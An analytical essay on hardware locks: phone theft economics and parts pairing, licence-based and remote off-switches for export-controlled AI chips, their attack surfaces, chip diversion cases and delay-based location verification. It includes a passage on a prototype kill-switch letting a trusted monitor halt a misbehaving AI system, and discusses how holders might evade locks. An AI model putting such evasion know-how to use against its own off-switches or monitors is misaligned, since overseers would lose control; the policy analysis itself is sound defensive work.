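A phone that nobody can unlock still contains a screen, a battery, cameras and chips, and almost all of them have buyers in Huaqiangbei. Apple told the committee that a phone's parts can sometimes be worth more in total than the phone itself, and that the most valuable are electronic parts that are difficult to counterfeit. If the parts were usually worth more, a lock would not reduce what a thief could earn. But they may be worth more mainly in older phones, whose resale price has dropped while people still need parts to repair them.

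Witnesses disagreed about how many stolen phones are broken up for parts. Dion Price, the chief executive of Trustonic, which locks phones for mobile operators and lenders, put the share at 7% to 9% worldwide. Apple thinks the market for these parts may be significant but gave no figure. Both companies have an interest in the answer. Trustonic sells locks for whole phones, which do not protect individual parts. Apple had recently introduced a lock for parts and was under pressure to do more about whole phones.

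They could both be right, at different times. As long as thieves can get most phones working again, few will strip them for parts. Better locks should therefore push more stolen phones into the parts trade, so a low share stripped for parts in 2025 is weak evidence of the share a few years later.

### How much of the price survives

A locked phone keeps a share S/P of its value, where S is its salvage value and P is the price of the same model in working order. MacRumors does not report the "market price" of a locked phone, so this share has to be estimated from indirect evidence. The best available evidence is what exporters pay for stolen phones in London.

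Scates told MPs that gangs buy stolen phones on the street for £300 to £400, which is between 23% and 40% of the price of a new phone (about £1,000 to £1,300). In the earlier table the phone thief spent only 5 on each phone. That is reasonable for the person on the bike, but the exporter buys his stock, much as a chip smuggler does, and can lose money on it.

Let w be the share of an exporter's phones that he manages to sell in working order. His average profit on each phone is

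wP + (1 − w)S − A

where A is what he paid. The table sets P at 100 and A at 30, and leaves out freight and other costs.

| Share sold in working order (w) | Profit if a locked phone is worth nothing (S = 0) | Profit if a locked phone is worth 20 (S = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 45 | 50 |
| 50% | 20 | 30 |
| 25% | −5 | 10 |
| 0% | −30 | −10 |

As long as exporters can reactivate most phones, the salvage value of the locked ones hardly matters, and exporters could throw them away. A street price of £300 therefore doesn't prove that locked phones are worth anything. If exporters can reactivate only 25% of phones, selling parts from the locked ones makes the difference between a loss and a profit. If exporters kept paying 30 when they could reactivate only 10%, locked phones would have to be worth at least 22 on average for the exporters to avoid a loss.

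These results assume that a working phone sells for the British price of a new one. If it sold for only 60% of that price, an exporter whose locked phones were worthless would need to sell half of his stock in working order, instead of 30%, to break even.

Apple checked a sample of more than 4,000 stolen iPhones for the police. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts* reports that 70% had Activation Lock enabled and 84% later connected to Apple's network. Even if every phone without the lock connected, locked phones that connected must make up at least 54% of the sample, which is more than three-quarters of all the locked phones.

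But a phone can connect to Apple without being usable. A locked iPhone contacts Apple's server during set-up, before it asks for the owner's credentials, so a failed attempt to activate one might count as a connection. Commander James Conway, who led the force's work on phone theft, told MPs that people abroad were using about 75% of the exported phones in the sample. If that estimate is based only on connections, it is probably too high.

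Rowley, the police commissioner, said in June 2026 that most stolen phones were being reactivated through security flaws a few months earlier, but that only a minority now were. *Phone theft falls as Met secures agreement with Apple* (Police Professional, 2026) likewise reports that many phones in a recent sample had not been reactivated. Neither source gives a percentage. If the share of phones reactivated has fallen to a quarter or less, the street price should have fallen too, unless the phones' value as parts is keeping it up. LBC quotes Snapchat advertisements that offer children up to £380 for an iPhone and a £100 bonus for ten, but these prices were already in the news in March, so they cannot show whether the price has fallen since.

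A lower price might also increase theft. Zotovic told MPs that organised gangs may steal more phones to make up the lost income, and concluded that a lock should aim to destroy a phone's value completely. Her argument holds only if gangs aim for a fixed income and could easily steal more than they do. London's recent experience does not support it. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) reports that thefts have dropped to their lowest level in four years, although heavy policing during the same period could have hidden an increase caused by lower prices.

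### Locks on the parts themselves

The obvious way to discourage stripping is to make the parts worth less. Parts pairing uses software to tie a component to one device, so that it works poorly or not at all in another. In October 2024 Apple began combining pairing with Activation Lock, under the name Activation Lock for parts. When someone fits a component from a locked iPhone to another iPhone, the second phone detects where the component came from.

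When a part from a locked iPhone is fitted in another, the second phone asks for the previous owner's Apple account credentials (Android Authority, 2024). Without them, the user can dismiss the warning and continue using the phone. According to The Mac Observer's *How To Use Activation Lock for Parts on iOS 18*, the part still works but the phone will not calibrate it, so some features are missing. Apple's written evidence likewise states that parts work in another iPhone of the same model, with certain features impaired.

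The effect on value must vary greatly between parts. A Face ID sensor that cannot perform Face ID is nearly worthless. A replacement battery without health monitoring still powers the phone, and a display without True Tone, which adjusts the screen's colours to the surrounding light, is still usable. Price told MPs that a screen for a top-end iPhone can cost several hundred dollars, so the difference in value is large. A customer who wants a cheap repair may not care about True Tone, or may never learn why it is missing.

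In an August statement, Apple (2025) says the lock covers parts of the iPhone 15 and later, such as the Face ID sensor, display and battery. heise's *Individual part lock against theft* also lists the camera and the Touch ID fingerprint sensor. Apple does not mention individual chips, which also have buyers in Huaqiangbei.

There is little evidence so far that the lock has changed prices or thefts. Apple says that components from stolen phones now have "limited resale value" but gives no prices. Davis told MPs in June 2025 that the first fall in London's thefts might be a sign that such measures were working. The police credited their own operations, which took place over the same period, so it is not possible to tell from the totals which explanation is right.

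A comparison like the one van Ours and Vollaard made for car immobilisers would be a better test. If the lock for parts starts with the iPhone 15, used iPhone 15 displays should have fallen in price more than iPhone 14 displays after October 2024, allowing for age. A researcher would first have to establish which models the lock covers, since Notebookcheck reported before the launch that it would cover the iPhone 12 and newer.

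### The dispute with repairers

Independent repairers dislike parts pairing, whether or not it deters thieves, because it lets a manufacturer decide whose repairs work properly. A repairer can take a working display from a phone with a dead circuit board and fit it correctly to another phone, which may still lack some features. This gives customers a reason to pay the manufacturer's prices, and good parts go to waste.

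Apple replies that its lock is aimed at thieves. In a statement quoted by the trade publication Resource Recycling, it said that customers and law enforcement officials had asked for Activation Lock, and that a phone restricts calibration only when the part comes from a device with Activation Lock or Lost Mode enabled. This answers much of the objection, but it does not help a recycler who buys old phones in bulk, because some of their lawful owners will have forgotten to turn the lock off and the recycler has no easy way to find them.

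The London police want phone makers to go further. Bennett reports in *Met chief tells tech giants to make stolen phones ‘unusable bricks’* that their demands include an end to the sale of parts without matching serial numbers. Applied strictly, that would stop lawful salvage along with theft, since every used part comes from another phone. A rule that blocks only parts from phones that are still locked or reported stolen by their owners would hurt repairers much less. Apple already does something close to this, although it impairs the parts rather than making them unsaleable, as the police want.

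### When a lock removes most of the value

A lock has to do three things to destroy most of a stolen phone's value. The first is to cover the parts. The phone in which a part is installed must check the part's serial number, and a feature that buyers will pay for must depend on the result. Apple's lock meets this standard for the Face ID sensor but largely fails it for the display.

The lock also works only if the buyer needs the maker's servers, preferably more than once. Activation Lock mainly checks a phone during setup, so anyone who gets past that check can sell a phone that works normally. Price described a stricter system in which a phone checks a list every time it powers on and locks before the welcome screen appears. The police request to Apple and Google relies on a similar idea, since few people would pay full price for a smartphone that cannot use online services.

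Finally, nobody within the thief's reach should be able to release the lock. Apple leaves that power with the victim, who is easy to contact and frighten. Trustonic's customers are often companies that sell phones on credit and keep the power to unlock them, so a thief who threatens the person who was carrying the phone is threatening someone who cannot unlock it.

Price said that in Mexico one such company had been losing 35% of the phones it financed to missed payments, fraud and theft, and that his system cut the losses to less than 1% in 18 months. He was describing a product he sells, and much of the improvement may have come from borrowers who started paying. He conceded that his locks don't stop phones from being stripped for parts. When only one company in a country adopts the locks, he said, thieves typically turn to its competitors within six to nine months.

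The last two conditions are harder to meet for AI chips. Phone buyers want online services, but an accelerator can train a model without ever contacting its manufacturer, unless it needs a licence that expires. A phone thief has to trick or threaten the owner into releasing the lock, whereas a company that diverts its own chips would release it willingly, so someone other than the buyer must hold the power to unlock them.

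## Choosing how an AI chip is switched off

An expiring licence protects against diversion better than a remote command, because the holder of a diverted chip can block the command by keeping the chip offline. But the licence puts a greater burden on honest owners, and nobody has yet built one into an AI chip on sale.

### A command or a licence

James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* rejects the remote command for this reason and proposes a dead man's switch, which acts when an expected signal stops coming.

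*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a licence a chip needs for all general use is in effect a remote off-switch, because the authority can refuse to renew it. The authority must still learn that someone has diverted the chip, but then it only has to refuse the next renewal, whereas a shutdown command would have to reach the chip.

Activation Lock on phones is more like a licence than a shutdown command, but a phone needs to be released only once, while an AI chip would need a new licence every few days or weeks to keep running.

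An expired licence can slow a chip instead of stopping it completely. Ansari cites a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed GPU falls back to 1% of its performance, so a buyer would need a hundred of them to do the work of one. A gentler limit would leave a diverter with more computing power. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a paper by Princeton engineers, reports simulations in which an A100's speed could be cut by up to 80%, so that five chips would do the work of one. At the smuggler's illustrative price of 60 per chip, five would cost 300. A government might pay that, even though it is three times the market price of a working chip.

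The effect of the Princeton limits also depends on the task. Making the chip's shared cache (a small, fast memory) eight times slower to respond cut a language model's speed by 80% when writing its answer, but by only 3% when reading the question. The simulations covered running finished models, not training them. A complete halt is a simpler response to diversion and leaves the holder less computing power to use.

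### What each asks of an honest owner

A remote command requires no routine work from the owner, but the owner must keep open a channel through which an outsider can stop the machine, and trust that nobody will use it by mistake or break into it. As examples of what could stop, Nvidia lists uses of its GPUs that include medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic management. A lock for export-controlled accelerators might not cover most of these machines, but hospitals and public services also rent computing power from data centres that it would cover.

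Some data centres are air-gapped, meaning they have no outside connection, so a command could not reach them without ending that isolation. A licence could reach them without a connection, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests carrying it in on a physical drive.

With licences, the owner must regularly report the chips' identity numbers, apply for licences and load them. An operator with 10,000 chips and week-long licences would load about 1,400 a day, using software. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) argues that most owners are large companies that can manage this work and would probably prefer it to giving regulators remote access. A university with a few dozen chips may find the paperwork harder.

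Each renewal also gives the authority a chance to demand more from the chip's owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions making renewal conditional on reports of a chip's activity or location. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in a plan to halt dangerous training runs worldwide. Owners who accept a lock against smuggling therefore have reason to ask what else it might later be used to enforce.

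### Petrie's firmware design

Petrie's 2024 design is the most detailed published plan for adding a licence to existing chips. It requires only a firmware update.

After secure boot, the chip searches its local memory for a licence. It checks the device identity, the licence number and the regulator's signature, using a public key in the firmware. It also checks that the allowance is sensible, for example that it isn't negative.

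If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message and does not compute. If one passes, the chip records the licence's number in secure permanent memory, adds the licence's allowance to a usage meter and runs normally. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence.

The meter counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's operations. O'Gara and colleagues list alternatives, such as energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory, that could give a regulator more information about what the chip is doing. Clock cycles are enough for Petrie's purpose, which is only to switch the chip on or off, and every AI chip can already count them. A chip with several clocks can also compare them and discard its remaining allowance if they disagree.

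The record of used licences and rollback protection both depend on permanent memory that the holder cannot rewrite. The H100 must have some such memory, but its public documents do not show how much is free. Petrie guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds of unused bits.

### How long a licence can last

The number of free bits limits how short a licence can be. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. For a chip that runs continuously at 1.7 billion cycles per second,

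10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) = about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days

A permanent bit works like a fuse that the chip can burn but never restore. If each licence uses up one bit, then

shortest licence = working life ÷ number of free bits

To cover a chip's five-year life (1,826 days), each licence must last about 18 days if 100 bits are free, or about 91 days if only 20 are. The 6.8-day licence would need 269 bits, which is possible on Petrie's estimate but far from certain.

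The length matters because the chip keeps running on the licences it already has. If the holder has k unused licences, each of length L, then

longest possible use after renewals stop = (k + 1) × L

The table shows how long stored licences delay the cut-off. Its last column gives the share of honestly owned chips that would stop if the licensing office closed for a week and nobody had spare licences, assuming renewal dates are spread evenly.

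| Free bits | Licence length | Longest use with no spares | Longest use with four spares | Honest chips that stop in a one-week closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 269 | 6.8 days | 7 days | 34 days | All |
| 100 | 18 days | 18 days | 91 days | 38% |
| 20 | 91 days | 91 days | 457 days | 8% |

One spare licence would keep every honest owner's chip working through the closure. But the regulator would also give a spare to any diverter it mistook for an honest owner, which would double the time that the diverter could keep using the chip.

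A shell company could stockpile licences in Malaysia and ship them with the chips, because licences in Petrie's basic design have no expiry date and the meter does not run while the chip is off. An expiry date would prevent this only if the chip had a clock that its holder could not set back. Petrie suggests that regulators issue more licences only after attestation proves that a chip has used its old ones.

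Stored licences also affect the smuggler's profit. Suppose he spent 60 on a chip whose value of 100 is spread evenly over twenty 91-day licences, and whose parts still sell for 20 at the end. A buyer should pay about 25 for the chip with one licence and about 45 with five, so the smuggler would lose money in both cases. He would break even at eight licences, or two years of use. Long licences are therefore a weak way to deny use of a chip, but they can still deter people who want a profit if the regulator keeps the number of stored licences small.

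Restarts make the shortage of bits worse. When a chip loses power, it loses the rest of its current allowance and needs a fresh licence to start again. A chip with 20 free bits that restarted once a month would use the last one after 20 months, however long each licence was. It could then accept no more licences and would stop working, even for an honest owner.

Petrie offers another method for chips with too little secure memory to keep a permanent record of old licences. Each time the chip starts, it produces a request containing a random number, and the regulator signs a reply that is valid only for that request. This removes the need for the record, but the owner has to obtain a new reply after every restart.

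### Many switches in one chip

A firmware lock relies on one small part of the chip to check whether the chip is allowed to run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading this check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple function the chip needs, such as adding numbers or passing data in the right direction.

The blocks use the request-and-reply method. A block generates a 128-bit random number and sends it to the authority, usually through the chip's owner. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature before increasing its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance, and when it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a smuggler cannot build up an allowance in Malaysia and use it after shipping the chip elsewhere.

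Petrie estimates that one block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari considers the estimate tight, because experience with payment cards shows that protection against physical attacks takes up space. But even if that protection tripled the size of every block, the total would be only 1.5%. Ansari also raises the design effort, which is a bigger problem. Chip designers would have to fit the blocks among circuits with strict timing requirements, and a fault in a block could stop a lawful owner's chip.

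Redundancy helps most against attacks that must be repeated block by block. Suppose a chip has 1,000 blocks, an attacker must alter 501 of them, and each alteration has a 1% chance of ruining the chip. The chance that the chip survives all 501 alterations is 0.99^501, or about 0.7%. If the risk per alteration is only 0.1%, the chance of survival rises to 61%, and the chip would need about 10,000 blocks to bring that back down to 0.7%.

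This calculation treats the blocks as independent, but they are not if they share a design. A logical mistake in one would be in all of them, and a leaked signing key would satisfy them all. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none.

One version without cryptography stores 10,000 secret bits that the authority also knows. Each licence request is for 50 of them. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know up to half the secret and would have to guess around 25 bits of the next reply. At one guess per second, trying every combination would take about a year. This is much weaker than a digital signature, but it would still protect the blocks that use it if someone broke the signature scheme.

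The design also makes renewal a larger task. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, or two billion licences a day. Each chip would also send out about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data, and the operator of an air-gapped data centre might worry that this data could leak secrets.

Ansari compares this approach with the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which puts enforcement in a single auxiliary processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but it is a single point of failure. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through it, and nobody has published how much this would reduce speed.

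### The Princeton prototype

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a senior thesis at Princeton University, describes a working prototype of a hardware off-switch. It appeared in April 2026, six days after Ansari reported that such switches lacked working prototypes. The switch is meant to stop a misbehaving AI system on the orders of a trusted outside monitor, rather than to disable chips that have been diverted or resold.

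The monitor sends a 64-byte encrypted message. A module on the chip scans data on its way to memory, detects the message, checks it with a stored secret key and then disables or slows the chip. The module uses a counter to reject old messages. Neither the operating system nor the AI model can detect the module or access it through software.

Forzani wrote the module as a register-transfer-level description, a detailed circuit design from which engineers can produce a physical chip. He added it to two small GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. In tests it accepted genuine messages, rejected repeated ones and switched computing off and on as intended. Checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, which is less than a millionth of a second at 1.7 billion cycles per second. He estimated that the cryptographic circuit would take up less than one millionth of a GPU's area.

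These results show that an off-switch can be small and fast. They are weaker evidence that it would work after diversion, because the module switches the chip off only when it receives a message, and a holder can prevent that by keeping the chip offline. The module also stores a secret on the chip, which a holder with good equipment might extract. Petrie's main design avoids that risk because a block needs only a public key to check a signature.

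The later Princeton work on throttling, co-authored by Forzani, explicitly assumes that nobody can alter the chip's circuits. That assumption is reasonable when the adversary is a computer program, but it leaves out the main difficulty with a smuggler, who has physical access to the chip.

### What exists in products

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report in which the regulator said American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied it, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The regulator's quoted statement offers no technical evidence. American researchers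 had published plans for such locks, but those plans do not show that Nvidia built them.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that need a licence to operate. Axios reports that versions of the technology are already available, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

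| Component | Stage reached |
|---|---|
| Secure boot, rollback protection and attestation | On sale in the H100 |
| Counters for operations, data transfer and power | On sale in the H100, but built for debugging and open to firmware |
| Paid licences for processor functions | Sold by Intel, now apparently abandoned |
| Command that disables a GPU | Circuit description tested on two small GPU designs |
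| Throttling through the cache | Simulated on a model of the A100 |
| Firmware licence for a whole AI chip | Published design |
| Thousands of security blocks | Published design |

Intel On Demand came closest to a licensed chip in commercial use. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that customers could unlock accelerators in certain Xeon server processors with a single payment or pay according to use. The fourth and fifth Xeon generations supported Intel On Demand, but the current Xeon 6 does not, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. TechSpot reports that Intel archived the supporting software on 10 November 2025.

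Customers disliked paying to activate circuits they had already bought, and TechRadar says Intel's On Demand scheme ended because they refused to do so. Intel had tried to sell processor features the same way with the Intel Upgrade Service, 15 years before On Demand ended. Ansari still described On Demand as commercially viable in April 2026, five months after Intel archived the software.

Intel's experience is good evidence that a chipmaker can ship a licence check, and that buyers resent one that brings them no benefit. It provides little evidence about how well such a lock would withstand attack. Intel locked only extra features on a processor that worked without them, so few people had a strong reason to break the lock. A lock on a whole AI accelerator would put far more money at stake.

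Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining lasted little more than a year against people who had physical possession of the cards and a financial motive to remove it. In February 2021 the company announced that a new gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at about half speed, so that miners would leave the cards for gamers. In March Nvidia mistakenly released a driver that lifted the limit on some of these cards. By May 2022 miners had software that restored full speed on most of the models that had the limit.

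The limiter is only partly comparable to a licence check. It had to distinguish mining from games, while Petrie expects a licence check to be simpler because it treats all work alike. But a simpler check would not prevent a mistake like the one in March 2021, when the manufacturer released software that disabled its own lock.

### Whether one attack opens every chip

A firmware flaw is dangerous because attackers who find it can exploit it on every chip that runs the same version. The manufacturer can fix the flaw and raise the minimum firmware version that chips accept, but only on chips whose owners install the update. Smugglers will not install it, so their chips keep the firmware they had when they were diverted, and attackers can search that firmware for flaws for as long as the chips work.

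Petrie wants independent researchers to test the firmware before release and earn rewards for reporting flaws. He would also like chipmakers to pay those rewards, which would give them a reason to be careful. These measures would make flaws rarer, and they matter most before the first locked chip leaves the factory.

The firmware design depends on two signing keys, the regulator's and the manufacturer's, and a leak of either does similar damage. A thief with the manufacturer's key could sign firmware that skips the licence check. An employee could also defeat the check by hiding a weakness in a genuine release.

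The security blocks do not depend on the manufacturer's key, because the authority's public key is built into the circuit and no firmware update can replace it. If the matching private key leaked, however, every chip built with that public key would stay exposed. If the authority instead lost all copies of its private key, every honest owner's chip would stop working permanently, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places. How to divide control of the keys is a separate question about the rights of lawful owners.

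Physical tampering usually has to be repeated for each chip. Ansari groups attackers by their resources. Commercial companies will mostly look for software flaws. Well-funded criminal groups could interfere with the power supply of selected chips or measure signals that leak from them. States have laboratories that can edit individual circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical even for them. A state's more serious option is to corrupt the chip's design or the factory, which would affect a whole production run.

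Making an attacker repeat an attack on each device protects cheap devices better than expensive ones. Under the earlier formula, an attempt to unlock an item is worthwhile if it costs less than u(P − S). With a one-in-four chance of success and parts worth 20% of the price, the limit is also 20% of the price. That is £200 for a £1,000 phone and $220,000 for a server that sells for $1.1 million on the Chinese black market. An attack that is too expensive to use on a phone could therefore be worth repeating on each AI server.

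The H100's security features do not protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack, according to a RAND report that Ansari cites. Petrie accepts that such attacks could defeat his firmware lock, but he assumes they would be expensive and unreliable across thousands of chips. Nobody has tested that assumption on a real AI accelerator with the lock installed, so any figure for u is a guess.

Ansari argues that a lock can be breakable as long as breaking it costs companies and criminal groups more than obeying the rules, and tampering by states leaves traces that inspectors can find. The standard for states comes from nuclear treaties, where inspectors know which sites to visit. It helps little with a diverted chip in a data centre that no inspector knows about.

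### Which chips could still receive a lock

The H100 and other chips with secure boot and rollback protection could probably use Petrie's update if they have some free permanent memory. Chips without rollback protection could not keep the lock in place. No update can add security blocks, because these are part of the chip's circuit.

Someone also has to install the update. Governments could require lawful owners to do so, or make it a condition of easy approval for future purchases, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Attestation would then show which chips had the new firmware and could no longer return to the old version. These measures would not persuade a company that has already diverted its chips, has no valid warranty and buys through shell companies, so H100s that unauthorised users already have are, for practical purposes, beyond the reach of an update.

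For chips still in lawful hands, Petrie estimated in 2024, without access to the chips' internal designs, that a manufacturer could build a first version in three months and a sturdier one in six, and begin installing it within a year. Making new chips with built-in locks takes much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before the new chips are widespread. By that estimate, if a manufacturer began in January 2027, the chips would become common between the middle of 2032 and the beginning of 2035.

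## Finding out that a chip has been diverted

A licensing authority has no reason to refuse a renewal until someone learns that the chip has moved, and the known cases suggest that finding out can take many months.

### Diversion routes and their scale

In the largest criminal case, US prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Press reports widely identify the manufacturer as Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). Brokers allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, the indictment values the shipments between late April and mid-May 2025 alone at $510 million or more.

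Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls and to three other counts, as The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports. The charges against the other two defendants remain allegations. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, denies them, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager, is a fugitive. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro.

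The case against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, starts from chips that are unaccounted for. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, while Nvidia had found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) therefore lists 50,000 chips as missing, though this does not prove that they went to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's investigation passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, and that on 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it. The listing was an administrative decision, not a court verdict. Megaspeed says it complies with the export laws, according to Infobae.

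Some chips are diverted through smaller channels. C4ADS (2026), an investigation of how restricted Nvidia chips reach China, includes purchases by universities. The smallest case that Epoch AI collected involves a college student with six A100s.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Its 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. The first takes the total alleged publicly, nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, discounts it for error and scales it up for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each one sells.

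The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. If half of the alleged chips, 150,000, did reach China, and investigators and journalists uncover a quarter of all smuggling, which is Epoch AI's central guess, the total is 600,000. It is 1.5 million if they uncover a tenth, and under 190,000 if they uncover 80%. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be quite different from the rate for chips.

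Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total, so the estimate depends heavily on two cases in which most of the allegations are unproven. Two earlier estimates are of a similar size, but they support it less than they appear to, because Epoch AI modelled its dealer calculation on one of them, by the Center for a New American Security, and the other started from the same figures.

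Nvidia disagrees about the scale. In an October statement quoted by Infobae, the company called the diversion found by authorities and the press a drop in the ocean compared with China's existing computing power. But by Epoch AI's figures, the publicly alleged cases alone would equal about a quarter of the computing power China had imported legally or made itself.

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips by renting time in data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* puts this at two-fifths of China's AI computing power. This is not diversion, because the chips stay where their licences allow, so a location check would not reveal it. A Commerce Department rule of 16 November 2026 restricts such rentals. It also requires export licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which should make it harder to divert chips through third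 countries.

### Checking location by response time

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that a chip is nearby. Delay-based location verification uses this fact with the help of landmark servers, which stand at known places. A landmark sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a key that identifies it and sends it back, and the landmark checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. From that time, AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, the landmark can calculate the chip's maximum possible distance:

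maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark, or within 1,000 km if the signal travelled entirely through fibre. The larger figure is safer because part of the route may run by radio, which is nearly as fast as light in a vacuum.

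A chip that should be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, might instead be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. From there, its reply would reach a landmark in Johor at least 17 milliseconds after the request, even along a perfectly straight path, and at least 26 milliseconds after it through fibre. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km of Johor and cannot be in Shenzhen.

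A slow reply proves much less. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Johor on a congested connection. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the shortest time, which removes some of the doubt. The method can clear a chip of suspicion but cannot show that it has been diverted.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the method as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export control. GPS signals also often fail to get through data centre walls.

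IAPS expects a software-only scheme to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That figure probably excludes the cost of most of the landmarks. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration with H100s used ordinary cloud servers as landmarks, so some of the new servers may be unnecessary. The highest estimate, $12.5 million a year, is 0.5% of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

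The signature shows that a particular key is near the landmark, which establishes the chip's location only if the key has never left the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. They propose recognising each GPU by characteristics of its hardware instead. Their method identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

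### Audits and company declarations

In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer inspected a warehouse that supposedly held some of the Supermicro servers. Prosecutors say that the real servers were already in China and that Sun and another broker had filled the warehouse with thousands of dummies. The Vanguard USA reports that security cameras filmed the two men allegedly using a hair dryer to transfer the serial-number stickers.

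An inspector would be much harder to deceive if they chose some of the machines at random, had them switched on and asked their GPUs for attestation, in which a GPU signs a random number with its key. A dummy server cannot do this, even if it carries a sticker moved from a real one.

In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be unannounced. An owner who knows the date has time to prepare. Even a perfect audit would not reveal a missing chip until the inspectors' next visit. If they come once a year, a chip that disappears on a random day stays undetected for six months on average.

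A company declaration removes the need for a visit, but it is only as reliable as the company that signs it. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted declarations only from companies headquartered in the United States, or their subsidiaries, and only if they kept continuous and secure control of the chips. Accepting a declaration is reasonable when the signer is a large American cloud company with a business to lose, but a shell company set up to divert chips would readily sign a false one.

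Sellers can check a customer's declaration against public records. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests comparing the declared use with the customer's actual line of business, and searching corporate filings for links to restricted companies. The search for links works before a sale, but it does not show where the chips go afterwards.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, examined the options in September 2026. It concluded that location pings are the cheapest, according to Infobae, which was relaying MIT Technology Review. Infobae says that they are also the hardest to evade. It gives no costs, but the ranking is plausible because a landmark can test thousands of chips automatically, whereas someone has to count them for an audit or an honest declaration. Data centres with no outside connection would still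 need audits, because their chips cannot answer a ping.

Tom's Hardware relays a report that US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in selected shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers. A tracker can reveal a route that is missing from the paperwork, but officials have to suspect the shipment before it leaves so that they can plant one.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 to let customers monitor their GPUs across several data centres. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use it. The software verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (Megaspeed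 alone had imported more than that) and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

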